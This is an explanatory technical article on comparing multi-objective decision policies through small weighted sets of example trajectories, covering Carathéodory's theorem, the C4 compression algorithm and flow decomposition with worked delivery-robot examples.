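# Comparing policies through small weighted sets of example trajectories

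## Policies, returns and the difficulty of comparing policies directly

A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of each action, in every situation that can arise. Route planners, warehouse robots and game-playing programs all follow policies, most of which have to serve several aims, such as speed, cost and safety. People weigh these aims differently, so a policy that suits one person may suit another badly. Researchers in multi-objective decision making study how to compute good policies for such problems and how to find out which policy a particular person would want.

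In *Eliciting User Preferences for Personalized Multi-Objective Decision Making through Comparative Feedback*, Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2023) proposed learning a person's preferences by showing them two policies at a time, each as a few weighted example runs, and asking which they prefer. The paper is theoretical, and its results are proofs and algorithms. Part of its motivation is that people struggle to interpret a policy as a computer stores it.

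### A delivery robot as a Markov decision process

The usual model is the Markov decision process, which describes a sequence of decisions whose outcomes depend partly on chance. One example is a robot that carries parcels from a depot to a customer's door. Its *state* is the junction where it stands, plus anything else that affects what happens next, such as whether a crowd fills the street ahead. Its *actions* are the streets it can take. The *transition probabilities* give the chance of each possible next state for each state and action. For example, a robot that heads from the depot to the market square has a 75% chance of finding the square clear and a 25% chance of finding it crowded. The word "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. The *horizon* H is the number of steps in a run, say ten.

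One complete run of a policy, from the depot to the last step, produces a *trajectory*, the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁, …, s_H. Because the crowds vary, a single policy can produce many different trajectories.

Each step earns a reward on each of k *objectives*. For the robot let k be 2, with points for speed and points for safety. Shao and colleagues let each reward lie between 0 and 1 per step, so a ten-step run earns at most 10 points on either objective. The sum over a trajectory τ is its *return vector*:

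Φ(τ) = Σ R(sₜ, aₜ), with t running from 0 to H − 1.

The *value vector* of a policy, V = E[Φ(τ)], is the average of the return vectors over all the runs it can produce, weighted by their probability. Suppose one policy sends the robot through the market. With probability 0.75 the square is clear and the run earns 8 points for speed and 6 for safety. Otherwise the square is crowded and the run earns 4 and 2. The value vector is then 0.75 × (8, 6) + 0.25 × (4, 2) = (7, 5). A second policy takes the ring road and earns (5, 8) every time.

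Which policy is better depends on the person. Shao and colleagues describe each person by a hidden *preference vector* w, with one non-negative weight for each objective. They define the personal value of a policy as the inner product ⟨w, V⟩, which is the sum of the policy's averages, each multiplied by its weight. If the objectives are speed and safety, in that order, someone who cares twice as much about speed as about safety has w = (2, 1).

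| Policy | Value vector (speed, safety) | Personal value for w = (2, 1) | Personal value for w = (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Through the market | (7, 5) | 19 | 17 |
| Ring road | (5, 8) | 18 | 21 |

This linear form is common. *Preference-based Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Luan and Jia, 2025) also uses it, with weights that sum to 1 and a discount on later rewards instead of a fixed horizon. Linearity is a strong assumption because it makes the tenth point of safety count exactly as much as the first. *Ordered Preference Elicitation Strategies for Supporting Multi-Objective Decision Making* (Zintgraf, Roijers and colleagues, 2018) makes the weaker assumption that a person's utility rises with every objective, though it may rise steeply at first and flatten out later.

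### Why people get comparisons and not a request for weights

If users could state their preference vectors, a planner could combine the rewards into a single number and solve an ordinary one-objective problem. Shao and colleagues give the example of a driver who weights scenery 3, traffic 2 and road surface 1. They doubt that users can state such weights, especially for sequential decisions. The weights also depend on the units. A weight of 3 on scenery is meaningless unless one knows how many scenery points a typical drive earns, and if a planner switched from minutes to seconds, the same driver would need a different weight on time.

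They therefore use only the *comparison query*, in which a person says which of two policies they prefer. In their model, the person names the policy they value more if the two values differ by more than a small threshold ε, and otherwise answers "indistinguishable". The person with w = (2, 1) values the market route at 19 and the ring road at 18, so with ε = 1 they cannot tell the two apart. Doubling both weights, to (4, 2), would keep the ranking of all policies the same but widen the gap to 2, which the person would notice. The length of w therefore represents how discerning someone is.

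Within that threshold, the model allows for no errors, but real people make them. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues had contractors compare pairs of one- to two-second video clips of simulated robots and Atari games. The contractors could prefer one clip, call the two equal or say they could not compare them. The learning algorithm allowed for a 10% chance that any answer was random.

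The case for asking people for comparisons rather than numbers rests partly on experience. Christiano and colleagues write that people found it much easier to give consistent comparisons than consistent scores. Zintgraf and colleagues, drawing on earlier research, add that scores change with a person's mood, which may depend on something as trivial as the weather, while relative judgements are more stable over time. *Fair Division Under Inaccurate Preferences* (2026) describes asking people for exact numerical values as error-prone and mentally burdensome. Nearly all of this concerns scores for items such as films or clips, so it counts only by analogy against asking people for weights on objectives. Comparisons also do not always lead to better learning. When Christiano and colleagues trained their system on simulated answers, comparisons worked much better than scores on the robot tasks,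 where the scale of the rewards varied a great deal, but neither format was consistently better on the Atari games.

There is also evidence that people can supply usable numbers if the question is concrete enough. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, asked five labellers how much they would pay to replace one chatbot answer with another, for more than 25,000 pairs of answers. The labellers reported that this took only 6 to 10% longer than picking the better answer. A model trained on the amounts predicted unseen amounts with a squared error about 56% smaller than that of a model trained only on choices. That test favours the model trained on amounts, and the payments were hypothetical. Still, the labellers were valuing the difference between two answers in front of them, which is much easier than weighting "safety" in the abstract.

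### What to put in front of the person

A comparison query could show two policies directly, each written out as a table of states and actions, but such tables are hard to judge. For a city with 2,000 junctions, each of them clear or crowded, the robot's table has 4,000 lines, such as "junction 412, street clear: turn left". Shao and colleagues ask how anyone could judge the safety of a car from such a list. The effect of turning left at junction 412 depends on the transition probabilities, which are not in the table, and a reader would have to work through them for ten steps to learn what the policy does. Many modern policies have no table. Those of Christiano and colleagues were neural networks, which store the rule as many numerical parameters.

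One alternative to comparing whole policies is to compare single actions, such as turning left or right at a junction. *A Survey of Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (Wirth, Akrour and colleagues, 2017) explains that this demands a lot of the person judging, who has to know where each action leads in the long run. Judging only the immediate effect is easier, but the judgement applies only to that state and doesn't show how to weigh a small gain at one junction against a small loss at another. Comparing two states is slightly less demanding than comparing actions but still requires a guess about the future. According to the survey, whole trajectories are the least demanding to compare because the person can see the outcome.

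*Fusing Rewards and Preferences in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by contrast, argues that single states can be easy to compare, since one frame of a video game takes less effort to judge than a full video, and that the answers give a richer training signal. Christiano and colleagues tested this on their robot tasks and found that single frames would have needed significantly more comparisons to reach the same result. Longer clips gave the system more information per clip but less per frame, and people compared short clips nearly as fast as single states. This weakens the efficiency argument for very short fragments, at least for movement tasks.

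Fragments of any length have another problem, which *SP3O* (2026) takes from Knox and colleagues (2022). A person may prefer the fragment that ends nearer the goal even when both earn exactly the same reward. The person is judging what comes next as well as what the fragment shows, so an algorithm that attributes the preference only to the visible reward will learn the wrong thing. Complete runs avoid this problem because nothing comes after them.

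### GOOD, BAD and MEDIOCRE runs

Whole runs are therefore the best of these options for judging runs, but they have a flaw when used to judge policies. Shao and colleagues show this with a small example. One policy randomly yields either a GOOD run or a BAD run, and another always yields a MEDIOCRE run. Which policy does the person prefer?

A numerical example shows why single runs cannot settle this. Suppose a GOOD delivery is quick and safe and earns (5, 5), a BAD one leaves the robot stuck in traffic and earns (0, 0), and a MEDIOCRE one is fairly quick but careless and earns (4, 0). The random policy produces GOOD and BAD deliveries with equal probability, so its value vector is (2.5, 2.5). Two people weigh the rewards differently, one with w = (1, 1) and the other with w = (1.5, 0.5).

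| | Points (speed, safety) | Worth to w = (1, 1) | Worth to w = (1.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD run | (5, 5) | 10 | 10 |
| MEDIOCRE run | (4, 0) | 4 | 6 |
| BAD run | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| Policy: GOOD or BAD at even odds | (2.5, 2.5) | 5 | 5 |
| Policy: always MEDIOCRE | (4, 0) | 4 | 6 |

Both people rank the runs GOOD, MEDIOCRE, BAD, so they would give the same answers to any number of questions comparing two runs, even though the first person should have the random policy and the second the steady one.

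Pairing up runs from the two policies and counting wins does not help. Wirth and colleagues describe a method of this type, which ranks one policy above another if a person would, on average, choose its runs over the other's. Here the random policy wins whenever it produces a GOOD run, which is half the time, so the result is a tie for both people. The method can also pick the wrong policy. If the chance of a GOOD run rises to 60% and a MEDIOCRE run is worth 9, the random policy wins 60% of the pairings, although its average is 6 and the other policy's is 9.

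The answers don't show how strongly someone prefers one run to another, so some methods try to estimate this from how often people choose each one. In the Bradley–Terry model, which Christiano and colleagues use, the chance of choosing the better run rises with how much more it is worth. If MEDIOCRE is worth 4, the model predicts that GOOD beats it 99.8% of the time and that it beats BAD 98.2% of the time; if MEDIOCRE is worth 6, the two figures are swapped. The frequencies could therefore distinguish the two people in principle, but someone would have to answer the same question hundreds of times, and Whitfill and Slocum point out that real datasets typically hold one answer per pair. They also doubt that frequency measures importance. Almost everyone will prefer an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to one with it, and correct medical advice to dangerous advice, so the model treats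 the two improvements as equally large.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no algorithm given only which of two language model responses is better can always pick the most preferred model. Here a response corresponds to a run, and the model to a policy. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) similarly points out that populations whose members gain or lose very different amounts can produce identical pairwise data. Economists and computer scientists call the worst-case loss from working with such rankings *distortion*.

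Comparisons of single runs can still be useful. If the robot could also produce a run that earned exactly (2.5, 2.5), the first person would choose it over a MEDIOCRE run, 5 to 4, and the second would turn it down, 5 to 6, so one question would tell them apart. But the questioner can only use runs that the robot's policies can produce, and in this example none of them earns (2.5, 2.5).

A mixture can be used instead. If the two people choose between "half the time GOOD, half the time BAD" and "always MEDIOCRE", they give different answers under the linear model. Each person still says only which option they prefer, but that preference now depends on how close MEDIOCRE is to each extreme.

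One could present such a mixture by its averages alone. Zintgraf and colleagues had two traffic experts from the city of Amsterdam choose between signal settings using their average results on 11 measures of delay and queue length. Both experts found the tool useful, but they knew what the measures meant. An average can also describe a journey that never takes place. Shao and colleagues give the example of choosing between two ways to get to the airport. The drive takes 40 minutes nine times in ten and three hours when there is an accident, while the subway always takes an hour. The drive averages 54 minutes, although no single drive takes that time. Shao and colleagues propose showing the runs themselves with a weight on each, so the 40-minute drive appears at 90% and the three-hour drive at 10%, next to the one-hour subway ride.

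## Representing a policy's average return with a few weighted trajectories

Each of the two ways of getting to the airport is easy to show because it has at most two possible journeys. Most policies can produce far more runs than anyone could read. If each of the robot's ten steps can lead to either of two states, one policy has up to 2¹⁰ = 1,024 runs. With thirty steps, the maximum is over a billion. Shao and colleagues therefore look for a handful of runs and give them new weights so that their weighted average equals the average over all the runs.

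### The definition

For a problem with k objectives, a *weighted trajectory set* for a policy is a list of at most k + 1 trajectories τᵢ, each with a weight pᵢ, that meets three conditions:

- The weights are non-negative and sum to 1.
- Every trajectory is in the *support* of the policy, which means that the policy produces it with a probability above zero.
- The weighted average of the return vectors is exactly the value vector of the policy: V = Σ pᵢ Φ(τᵢ).

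Shao and colleagues call the last condition the *exact value property*. In the delivery example, the market route has such a set: the clear run, weighted at 75%, and the crowded run, weighted at 25%.

Weights can be read as shares of a whole if they are non-negative and sum to 1. Without that condition, a list might contain a run with a weight of −10%, which no reader could interpret as an outcome. In *Introduction to Coresets*, Jubran, Maalouf and Feldman (2019) study *coresets*, which are the same kind of summary for data in general. A coreset is small, usually weighted, and gives the same answers as the full data, exactly or approximately. They point out that the weights of an exact coreset can be negative and arbitrarily large unless they are constrained.

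The support condition keeps the runs realistic. Without it, a program that only had to match a total could join steps that never follow one another. Shao and colleagues give the example of a commuter who moves at 3 mph in Manhattan and, one step later, at 40 mph in New Orleans. The condition also excludes runs that are possible in the city but not under the policy, so a ring-road delivery cannot represent a policy that takes the market route.

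It also excludes invented averages, such as a made-up 54-minute drive to the airport. Jubran and colleagues show that one artificial point, the mean itself, is always enough to summarise a weighted average. They still see advantages in summaries made of real items, one being that people can interpret them.

The exact value property matters because of the linear model of preferences. If V = Σ pᵢ Φ(τᵢ), then for any preference vector w

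⟨w, V⟩ = Σ pᵢ ⟨w, Φ(τᵢ)⟩.

The person with w = (2, 1) values the clear market run at 22 and the crowded one at 10. The weighted average is 0.75 × 22 + 0.25 × 10 = 19, which equals the person's value for the whole policy. This equality holds for every w, so a planner can build the set before knowing anything about the user and show the same set to everyone. Shao and colleagues conclude that a comparison query can use sets in place of policies with no loss in answer quality. This is true of the person in their model, who responds to the weighted average, but their proof does not show that real people respond this way.

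### The value vector as a convex combination

A policy gives each trajectory a definite probability. To find it, multiply the probability of each action by the probability of the state that follows, step by step:

q(τ) = Π π(aₜ | sₜ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ), with t running from 0 to H − 1.

Here π(a | s) is the chance that the policy takes action a in state s, and P is the transition probability. The value vector is therefore V = Σ q(τ) Φ(τ), where the sum runs over every trajectory in the support.

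The probabilities are non-negative and sum to 1, and a weighted sum with such weights is called a *convex combination*. The complete list of runs, each weighted by its probability, therefore meets all three conditions, but it is too long. We still need to shorten it without changing the average.

Each return vector can be drawn as a point, with one axis for each objective. The *convex hull* of these points is the set of all their convex combinations. With two objectives, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around the points, and the value vector always lies in that area.

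With a single objective, the points lie on a line, and two of them are enough to represent the average. Suppose a drive takes 30 minutes with probability 0.2, 40 minutes with probability 0.5, 60 minutes with probability 0.2 and two hours with probability 0.1. The average is 50 minutes. Equal weights on the 40-minute and 60-minute drives give the same average, and so do weights of 7/9 and 2/9 on the shortest and longest drives. Any drive shorter than the average can be paired with any longer than the average, given the right weights. With two objectives, the points lie in a plane, and there are always three whose triangle contains the average, as Jubran and colleagues illustrate.

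The weights have to be adjustable. Equal weights on the 30-minute and two-hour drives would give an average of 75 minutes. Jubran and colleagues note that an unweighted subset cannot in general reproduce the mean, even for three points on a line.

### Carathéodory's theorem

The general result dates from the early twentieth century and is named after the mathematician Constantin Carathéodory:

*If a point in k-dimensional space is a convex combination of some collection of points, it is also a convex combination of at most k + 1 of them.*

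The proof removes points one at a time and adjusts the remaining weights to keep the average unchanged. Suppose we have n ≥ k + 2 points μ₁, …, μₙ with positive weights p₁, …, pₙ that sum to 1.

1. Append a 1 to each point, which turns it into a vector with k + 1 entries. There are now more vectors than entries, and such vectors are always *linearly dependent*. This means that some numbers x₁, …, xₙ, not all zero, satisfy Σ xᵢ(μᵢ, 1) = 0.
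2. Read this equation one entry at a time. The first k entries give Σ xᵢμᵢ = 0, and the appended one gives Σ xᵢ = 0. Numbers that sum to zero without all being zero include at least one positive and one negative number.
3. Change every weight from pᵢ to pᵢ − γxᵢ, where γ is any number. The average moves by −γ Σ xᵢμᵢ, which is zero, and the total weight changes by −γ Σ xᵢ, which is also zero.
4. Start with γ = 0 and increase it. Weights with a positive xᵢ shrink and weights with a negative xᵢ grow. Stop when the first shrinking weight reaches zero, which happens when γ equals the smallest ratio pᵢ/xᵢ among the positive xᵢ. No weight has become negative, and at least one point has dropped out.
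5. Repeat with the remaining points until at most k + 1 are left.

The appended 1 keeps the total weight unchanged. Without it, one could still find numbers xᵢ with Σ xᵢμᵢ = 0, but using them to shift the weights might change the total to 0.9 or 1.3.

For points with d coordinates, the extra entry does not raise the limit above d + 1, because it is always 1 and the lengthened points still lie in a flat space of d dimensions. Jubran and colleagues in places give a limit of d + 2 because they apply the theorem to the lengthened vectors. *Fast and Accurate Least-Mean-Squares Solvers* (Maalouf, Jubran and Feldman, 2019) uses the limit of d + 1. Its version of the proof subtracts the first point from all the others instead of appending a 1, which leads to the same numbers xᵢ.

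The theorem applies to policies with the return vectors as the points and the probabilities q(τ) as the weights. Return vectors have k entries, so at most k + 1 trajectories are enough. Each comes from the original list, so the policy can produce it.

The bound does not depend on the size of the problem. A robot with two objectives needs at most three runs, whether the city has 2,000 junctions or two million and whether a delivery takes ten steps or a thousand. More states and steps make the starting list of runs longer, but the proof shows that a list of any length can be reduced to three or fewer.

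### The C4 algorithm

Shao and colleagues turn the proof into an algorithm called C4, short for "Compress Convex Combination using Carathéodory's theorem". Its input is a set M of k-dimensional vectors with a probability p(μ) for each. For a policy, these are the return vectors, so a program also has to store a run that produced each one. Two runs with the same return count as one vector, with their probabilities added.

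1. Check the size of M. If it holds k + 1 vectors or fewer, stop and return them with their current weights.
2. Otherwise pick any k + 2 vectors from M. The others keep their weights for now.
3. Append a 1 to each of the chosen vectors and solve Σ xᵢ(μᵢ, 1) = 0 for the numbers xᵢ. This is a system of k + 1 equations with k + 2 unknowns, so it always has a solution other than all zeros.
4. Find the vector with the largest ratio of |xᵢ| to p(μᵢ), and call it μⱼ. Its weight is small compared with the rate at which it would change, so it can reach zero soonest.
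5. If xⱼ is negative, reverse the sign of every xᵢ. The equation still holds, and the weight of μⱼ will now shrink instead of growing.
6. Set γ = p(μⱼ)/xⱼ and subtract γxᵢ from the weight of each chosen vector. The weight of μⱼ becomes exactly zero. Any other vector with a positive xᵢ has a ratio no larger than that of μⱼ, so its weight cannot fall below zero, and vectors with a negative xᵢ gain weight.
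7. Remove every vector whose weight is now zero and return to the size check.

Step 4 differs slightly from the proof, which shifts weight in one direction until a vector drops out. C4 considers both directions and takes the one that needs the smaller shift to drop a vector. The algorithm of Maalouf and colleagues keeps whichever signs the solver returns. Both rules give valid sets, but the sets can differ.

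Each pass removes at least one of the initial |M| vectors, so C4 needs at most |M| passes. The slowest step in a pass is solving the equations, which takes O(k³) time, so the total running time is O(|M|k³).

Working with only k + 2 vectors at a time greatly reduces computation. The classical method includes all n points in every system of equations, and Maalouf and colleagues give its running time as O(n²d²) for points with d coordinates. Handling a few points at a time takes O(nd³), the same order as C4. For 1,024 runs and two objectives, n²d² is about 4.2 million and nd³ is about 8,200. These figures leave out constant factors, so they indicate only how the two methods scale. Faster constructions exist, but for policies the main obstacle is the size of |M|, since the number of possible runs can grow exponentially with the horizon.

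### A policy with four possible runs

Suppose a robot's policy can produce only four different deliveries, scored on speed and safety. Their returns are (10, 0), (0, 10), (10, 10) and (0, 0), with probabilities 0.3, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.2. The value vector is

0.3 × (10, 0) + 0.2 × (0, 10) + 0.3 × (10, 10) + 0.2 × (0, 0) = (6, 5).

With k = 2, the limit is three runs, so C4 has to remove one of the four. It picks k + 2 = 4 vectors, which is all of them, and appends a 1 to each to get (10, 0, 1), (0, 10, 1), (10, 10, 1) and (0, 0, 1). The first two add up to (10, 10, 2), and so do the last two, so one solution is x = (1, 1, −1, −1).

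The ratios of |xᵢ| to p(μᵢ) are about 3.3, 5, 3.3 and 5. The second and fourth runs tie for the largest, and the algorithm has no rule for breaking ties.

If it picks the second run, x₂ is already positive and γ = 0.2/1 = 0.2. It subtracts 0.2 from the weights of the first two runs and adds 0.2 to those of the last two, so the weights become 0.1, 0, 0.5 and 0.4. If it picks the fourth run, x₄ is negative, so it reverses the signs. It then adds 0.2 to the first two weights and subtracts 0.2 from the last two, which gives 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.

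| Run | Return (speed, safety) | Probability under the policy | Weight if the second run drops out | Weight if the fourth run drops out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First: fast but unsafe | (10, 0) | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Second: slow but safe | (0, 10) | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |
| Third: fast and safe | (10, 10) | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Fourth: failed | (0, 0) | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0 |
| Weighted average | | (6, 5) | (6, 5) | (6, 5) |

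Both averages are easy to check:

0.1 × (10, 0) + 0.5 × (10, 10) + 0.4 × (0, 0) = (1 + 5, 5) = (6, 5)

0.5 × (10, 0) + 0.4 × (0, 10) + 0.1 × (10, 10) = (5 + 1, 4 + 1) = (6, 5)

A person with w = (2, 1) values the policy at 17, and both sets give that figure. Both are exact, so a weighted trajectory set is not unique. Which one a user sees may depend only on the order in which a program stored the runs. The failed delivery has a real probability of 20%, but one set gives it a weight of 40% and the other leaves it out, so either could mislead a reader who takes the weights for probabilities.

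The two sets are the ends of a continuous range. For every γ from −0.2 to 0.2, the weights 0.3 − γ, 0.2 − γ, 0.3 + γ and 0.2 + γ give an average of (6, 5). The weights at γ = 0 are the policy's own probabilities, and a run's weight is zero only at the two ends.

No other choice of three runs works here. Obtaining (6, 5) would require weights of 0.6, 0.5 and −0.1 on the first, second and fourth runs, or −0.1, 0.6 and 0.5 on the second, third and fourth. In both cases one weight is negative because the value vector lies outside the triangle formed by the three returns. A policy with hundreds of different returns usually has many triangles that contain its value vector, so the result depends on the choice of vectors in step 2 as well as on the ties in step 4.

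### When fewer runs suffice, and when the bound is tight

Some policies need fewer than k + 1 runs because their runs do not vary much. One run represents the ring-road policy exactly, and the market route needs two.

Two trajectories can also be enough, depending on where the value vector falls. If the four deliveries above were equally likely, the average would be (5, 5), which is halfway between (10, 0) and (0, 10) and also halfway between (10, 10) and (0, 0). Either pair, weighted equally, would give this average. C4 would find one of the pairs because two weights would reach zero at the same time.

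Fewer runs are also enough when the objectives are linearly related. Suppose that each extra point of speed lowers safety by one point, so that the two always add up to 10. All the returns then lie on one line, and two runs are enough whatever the probabilities are. The same is true if one objective has the same total in every run, such as a toll that the robot pays on every delivery. In general, the number needed is at most the *rank* of the return vectors with a 1 appended to each, which is the largest number of them that are linearly independent. Jubran and colleagues state this limit for coresets whose weights may be negative. It also holds for non-negative weights, because the shifting argument works whenever the remaining vectors are linearly dependent.

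C4 does not exploit this by itself. Its size check compares the number of vectors with k + 1, so with two objectives it stops at three runs even if all three lie on a line. To get the shortest list this method allows, a program should test the remaining vectors for linear dependence and keep reducing the list if it finds any.

Other cases require k + 1 runs, so no general bound can be lower than that. One example has three objectives and four equally likely runs, with returns (10, 0, 0), (0, 10, 0), (0, 0, 10) and (0, 0, 0). The value vector is (2.5, 2.5, 2.5). Only the first run earns anything on the first objective, so its weight must be 0.25. The second and third runs must each have weight 0.25 for the same reason. The remaining 0.25 must go to the run that earns nothing, so all four runs are necessary. The same construction works for any k.

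The four-run delivery example also needs the full three runs. Two runs can only produce averages on the line segment between their returns. The four returns are the corners of a square, and (6, 5) is not on any of its sides or diagonals. Three runs are usually needed when the returns do not all lie on one line. A policy with finitely many runs has finitely many of these segments, which together cover no area, so a value vector rarely falls on one unless the problem has some special structure. With more objectives, the averages that k or fewer runs can produce likewise fill no volume.

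The length of the list therefore depends mainly on the number of objectives. With the Amsterdam traffic experts' 11 measures, an exact set for one signal setting could need 12 runs, and a comparison query between two settings could show the person 24 weighted runs.

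## Computing the set when the trajectories are too many to list

C4 needs a complete list of a policy's possible runs, and there may be on the order of |S|^H of them, where |S| is the number of states and H is the horizon. With 1,000 states and 100 steps, that is 10³⁰⁰ runs. Shao and colleagues give two algorithms that avoid the list. Unlike C4, both use the fact that all the runs come from one policy in one Markov decision process. Many runs therefore pass through the same states, and what follows a state does not depend on how the run got there.

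Both algorithms require a known model, meaning the exact transition probabilities and rewards. A later section covers the case where only a simulator is available and the program has to work from sampled runs. To keep the formulas short, we assume for now that the policy is deterministic, with one fixed action π(s) in each state s.

### Expanding and compressing

The first algorithm builds the runs one step at a time and keeps at most k + 1 of them at a time. It chooses which unfinished runs to keep using the average total reward each will have by the end, which it can compute in advance.

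Let V(s, h) be the vector of average returns that the policy earns in h steps from state s. With no steps left it earns nothing, so V(s, 0) = 0. For longer horizons,

V(s, h + 1) = R(s, π(s)) + Σ P(s′ | s, π(s)) V(s′, h),

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. A program fills in a table for one remaining step, then for two, and so on up to H, and each row uses only the row before it. This technique is called *dynamic programming*. For 1,000 states, 100 steps and three objectives, the table holds 300,000 numbers. One of its entries, V(s₀, H), is the value vector of the policy, so the program knows the correct average before it has built a single run.

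Now take a partial run τ that has made t steps and stands in state sₜ. Its score is the return so far plus the expected remainder:

J(τ) = Φ(τ) + V(sₜ, H − t).

This is the average return of all the complete runs that begin with τ. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Start with a single partial run that contains only the initial state s₀, and give it weight 1.
2. Replace each partial run τ with all its one-step extensions τ∘s, where s is any next state with a probability above zero. If τ had weight β(τ), give the extension the weight β(τ) × P(s | sₜ, π(sₜ)).
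3. Compute J for every extension and apply C4 to these vectors. At most k + 1 partial runs remain, with new weights.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the runs have H steps.

Step 2 only adds states that the policy can reach, so every finished run is in the policy's support.

The proof that the mean stays exact is by induction on the number of steps. The claim is that V = Σ β(τ) J(τ) after every round, where V is the value vector of the policy. It holds at the start, because the only partial run has weight 1 and its score is V(s₀, H). Suppose it holds after t steps. Extending τ adds the reward R(sₜ, π(sₜ)) whichever state comes next, so

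J(τ∘s) = Φ(τ) + R(sₜ, π(sₜ)) + V(s, H − t − 1).

Averaging over the next states and applying the recursion for V gives

Σ P(s | sₜ, π(sₜ)) J(τ∘s) = Φ(τ) + V(sₜ, H − t) = J(τ).

Splitting a partial run into its extensions therefore leaves the weighted average unchanged, and so does C4. After H steps there is nothing left to earn, so J(τ) = Φ(τ) and the claim becomes the exact value property. (The printed proof by Shao and colleagues has H − t where it should have H − t − 1. The slip does not affect the result.)

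As a small example, suppose there is one objective and a run has fifteen steps, of which only the first two involve chance. The first step leads to state A, B or C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the expected returns of the three partial runs are 10, 4 and 0. The policy's value is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.2. With k = 1, the algorithm may keep two runs. From A, the second step leads to D or E with equal probability, and from C it always leads to F.

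| Partial run | Expected return J | Weight before compression | Weight after compression |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0.5 | 0.62 |
| B | 4 | 0.3 | dropped |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 0.38 |
| A, then D | 12 | 0.31 | 0.517 |
| A, then E | 8 | 0.31 | dropped |
| C, then F | 0 | 0.38 | 0.483 |

In the first round C4 drops B and moves its weight to A and C, and the average is still 0.62 × 10 = 6.2. In the second round A's weight of 0.62 splits evenly between two extensions worth 12 and 8. C4 drops the one worth 8, and the average is again 0.517 × 12 ≈ 6.2. Each of the other thirteen steps has only one possible next state, so there is nothing more to compress.

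The policy produces the two surviving runs with probabilities 0.25 and 0.2, so the weights are even further from the probabilities than the averages suggest. The algorithm also cannot recover a partial run after dropping it. Three runs in ten pass through B, but the algorithm cannot select any of them after the first round.

J has to include the expected remainder. Suppose the robot earns nothing on its first step. A, B and C would then have the same return so far, and a program that compared only those returns would have no basis for keeping more than one of them. If it kept C, the finished set would average 0 instead of 6.2.

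Compressing after every step is an older idea. Litterer and Lyons (2010), in *High order recombination and an application to cubature on Wiener space*, used it to compute expected values of random processes in continuous time, a problem that arises in pricing financial derivatives. They started with a method that represents the process by weighted particles, each of which branches at every time step, so the number of particles grows exponentially. After each step, they added a compression that keeps a few of the existing particles and reweights them so that the averages of certain test functions stay the same. Ninomiya and Shinozaki (2025), in *A High-Order Recombination Algorithm for Weak Approximation of Stochastic Differential Equations*, reported numerical examples in which such a procedure prevented this growth.

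In that setting the test functions only approximate what matters about the future, but Litterer and Lyons show that compression raises the bound on the total error by at most a constant factor. For a policy with finitely many states, dynamic programming gives the expected future exactly, so the algorithm needs only the k entries of J as test functions, and compression adds no error.

### Flow decomposition

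The other algorithm first works out how often the policy makes each transition, then looks for a list of runs that matches those frequencies. It lays the states out in columns, one for each time step from 0 to H. Column t contains every state that the policy can reach at step t, so a junction that the robot can reach at several times appears in several columns. An edge joins state s in one column to state s′ in the next if the policy can move from s to s′. A complete run is a path from the first column to the last. Shao and colleagues add one artificial end point after the last column so that all paths finish in the same place.

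Probability moves through this graph like water through pipes. One unit enters at s₀ and divides at each state according to the transition probabilities. The flow on an edge is the probability that a run uses it. For the first column, f₀(s₀, s) = P(s | s₀, π(s₀)), and for later ones

fₜ(s, s′) = P(s′ | s, π(s)) × Σ fₜ₋₁(s″, s),

where the sum is the total flow into s. The value vector depends on the policy only through these flows and the rewards:

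V = Σ fₜ(s, s′) R(s, π(s)), summed over all steps t and all edges.

Any weighted list of paths that puts the right total weight on every edge therefore has the right average. The algorithm finds one by removing paths from the flow:

1. Pick a path from start to end on which every edge has a positive flow.
2. Find the smallest flow on the path and record the path with that number as its weight.
3. Subtract the weight from every edge on the path.
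4. Repeat until no flow is left.

Suppose the robot first takes street A with probability 0.7 or street B with probability 0.3. Both lead to the market square, which it leaves by street C with probability 0.6 or street D with probability 0.4. There are four possible runs. The program might begin with A–C, where the smaller flow is 0.6. Subtracting 0.6 from both streets leaves 0.1 on A, 0.3 on B, nothing on C and 0.4 on D. The path A–D then takes 0.1, and B–D takes the last 0.3.

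| Run | Probability under the policy | Weight in the list |
|---|---|---|
| A–C | 0.42 | 0.6 |
| A–D | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| B–C | 0.18 | not in the list |
| B–D | 0.12 | 0.3 |

The weights add up to 0.7 on A, 0.3 on B, 0.6 on C and 0.4 on D, as they should. This list is only one run shorter than the full one, but the difference grows quickly with more choices. With ten such choices in a row, there are 1,024 possible runs, and the algorithm records at most 11.

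The procedure always terminates. At every state between the start and the end, the flow in equals the flow out, and subtracting a path lowers both by the same amount. So as long as any flow is left, a path that leaves the start along an edge with positive flow can always continue to the end, and step 1 never fails. Each subtraction also reduces at least one edge to zero, the one with the smallest flow on the path, and no edge ever gains flow, so the number of recorded paths is at most the number of edges, |E|, which is at most about H|S|².

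That can still be a long list, so the program finishes by running C4 on the return vectors of the recorded paths. It doesn't use the rewards before this step, so if someone adds an objective or changes how the robot scores safety, the program can keep the recorded paths, compute their new returns and run C4 again. Expanding and compressing uses the rewards from the first round, so it would have to start over.

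### Running times

Expanding and compressing takes O(k⁴H|S| + kH|S|²) time. The first term is for compression, in which C4 processes at most (k + 1)|S| vectors in each of H rounds and takes time of order k³ per vector. The second term is for the dynamic program, which computes k averages for each of the H|S| pairs of state and remaining time, and each average is a sum over up to |S| next states.

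Flow decomposition takes O(H²|S|² + k³H|S|²) time. It removes up to |E| paths, using about H operations to find and subtract each one. C4 then processes up to |E| vectors.

| | Expanding and compressing | Flow decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Bound | k⁴H\|S\| + kH\|S\|² | H²\|S\|² + k³H\|S\|² |
| k = 3, \|S\| = 1,000, H = 100 | 8.1 million + 300 million | 10 billion + 2.7 billion |
| Total | about 308 million | about 12.7 billion |

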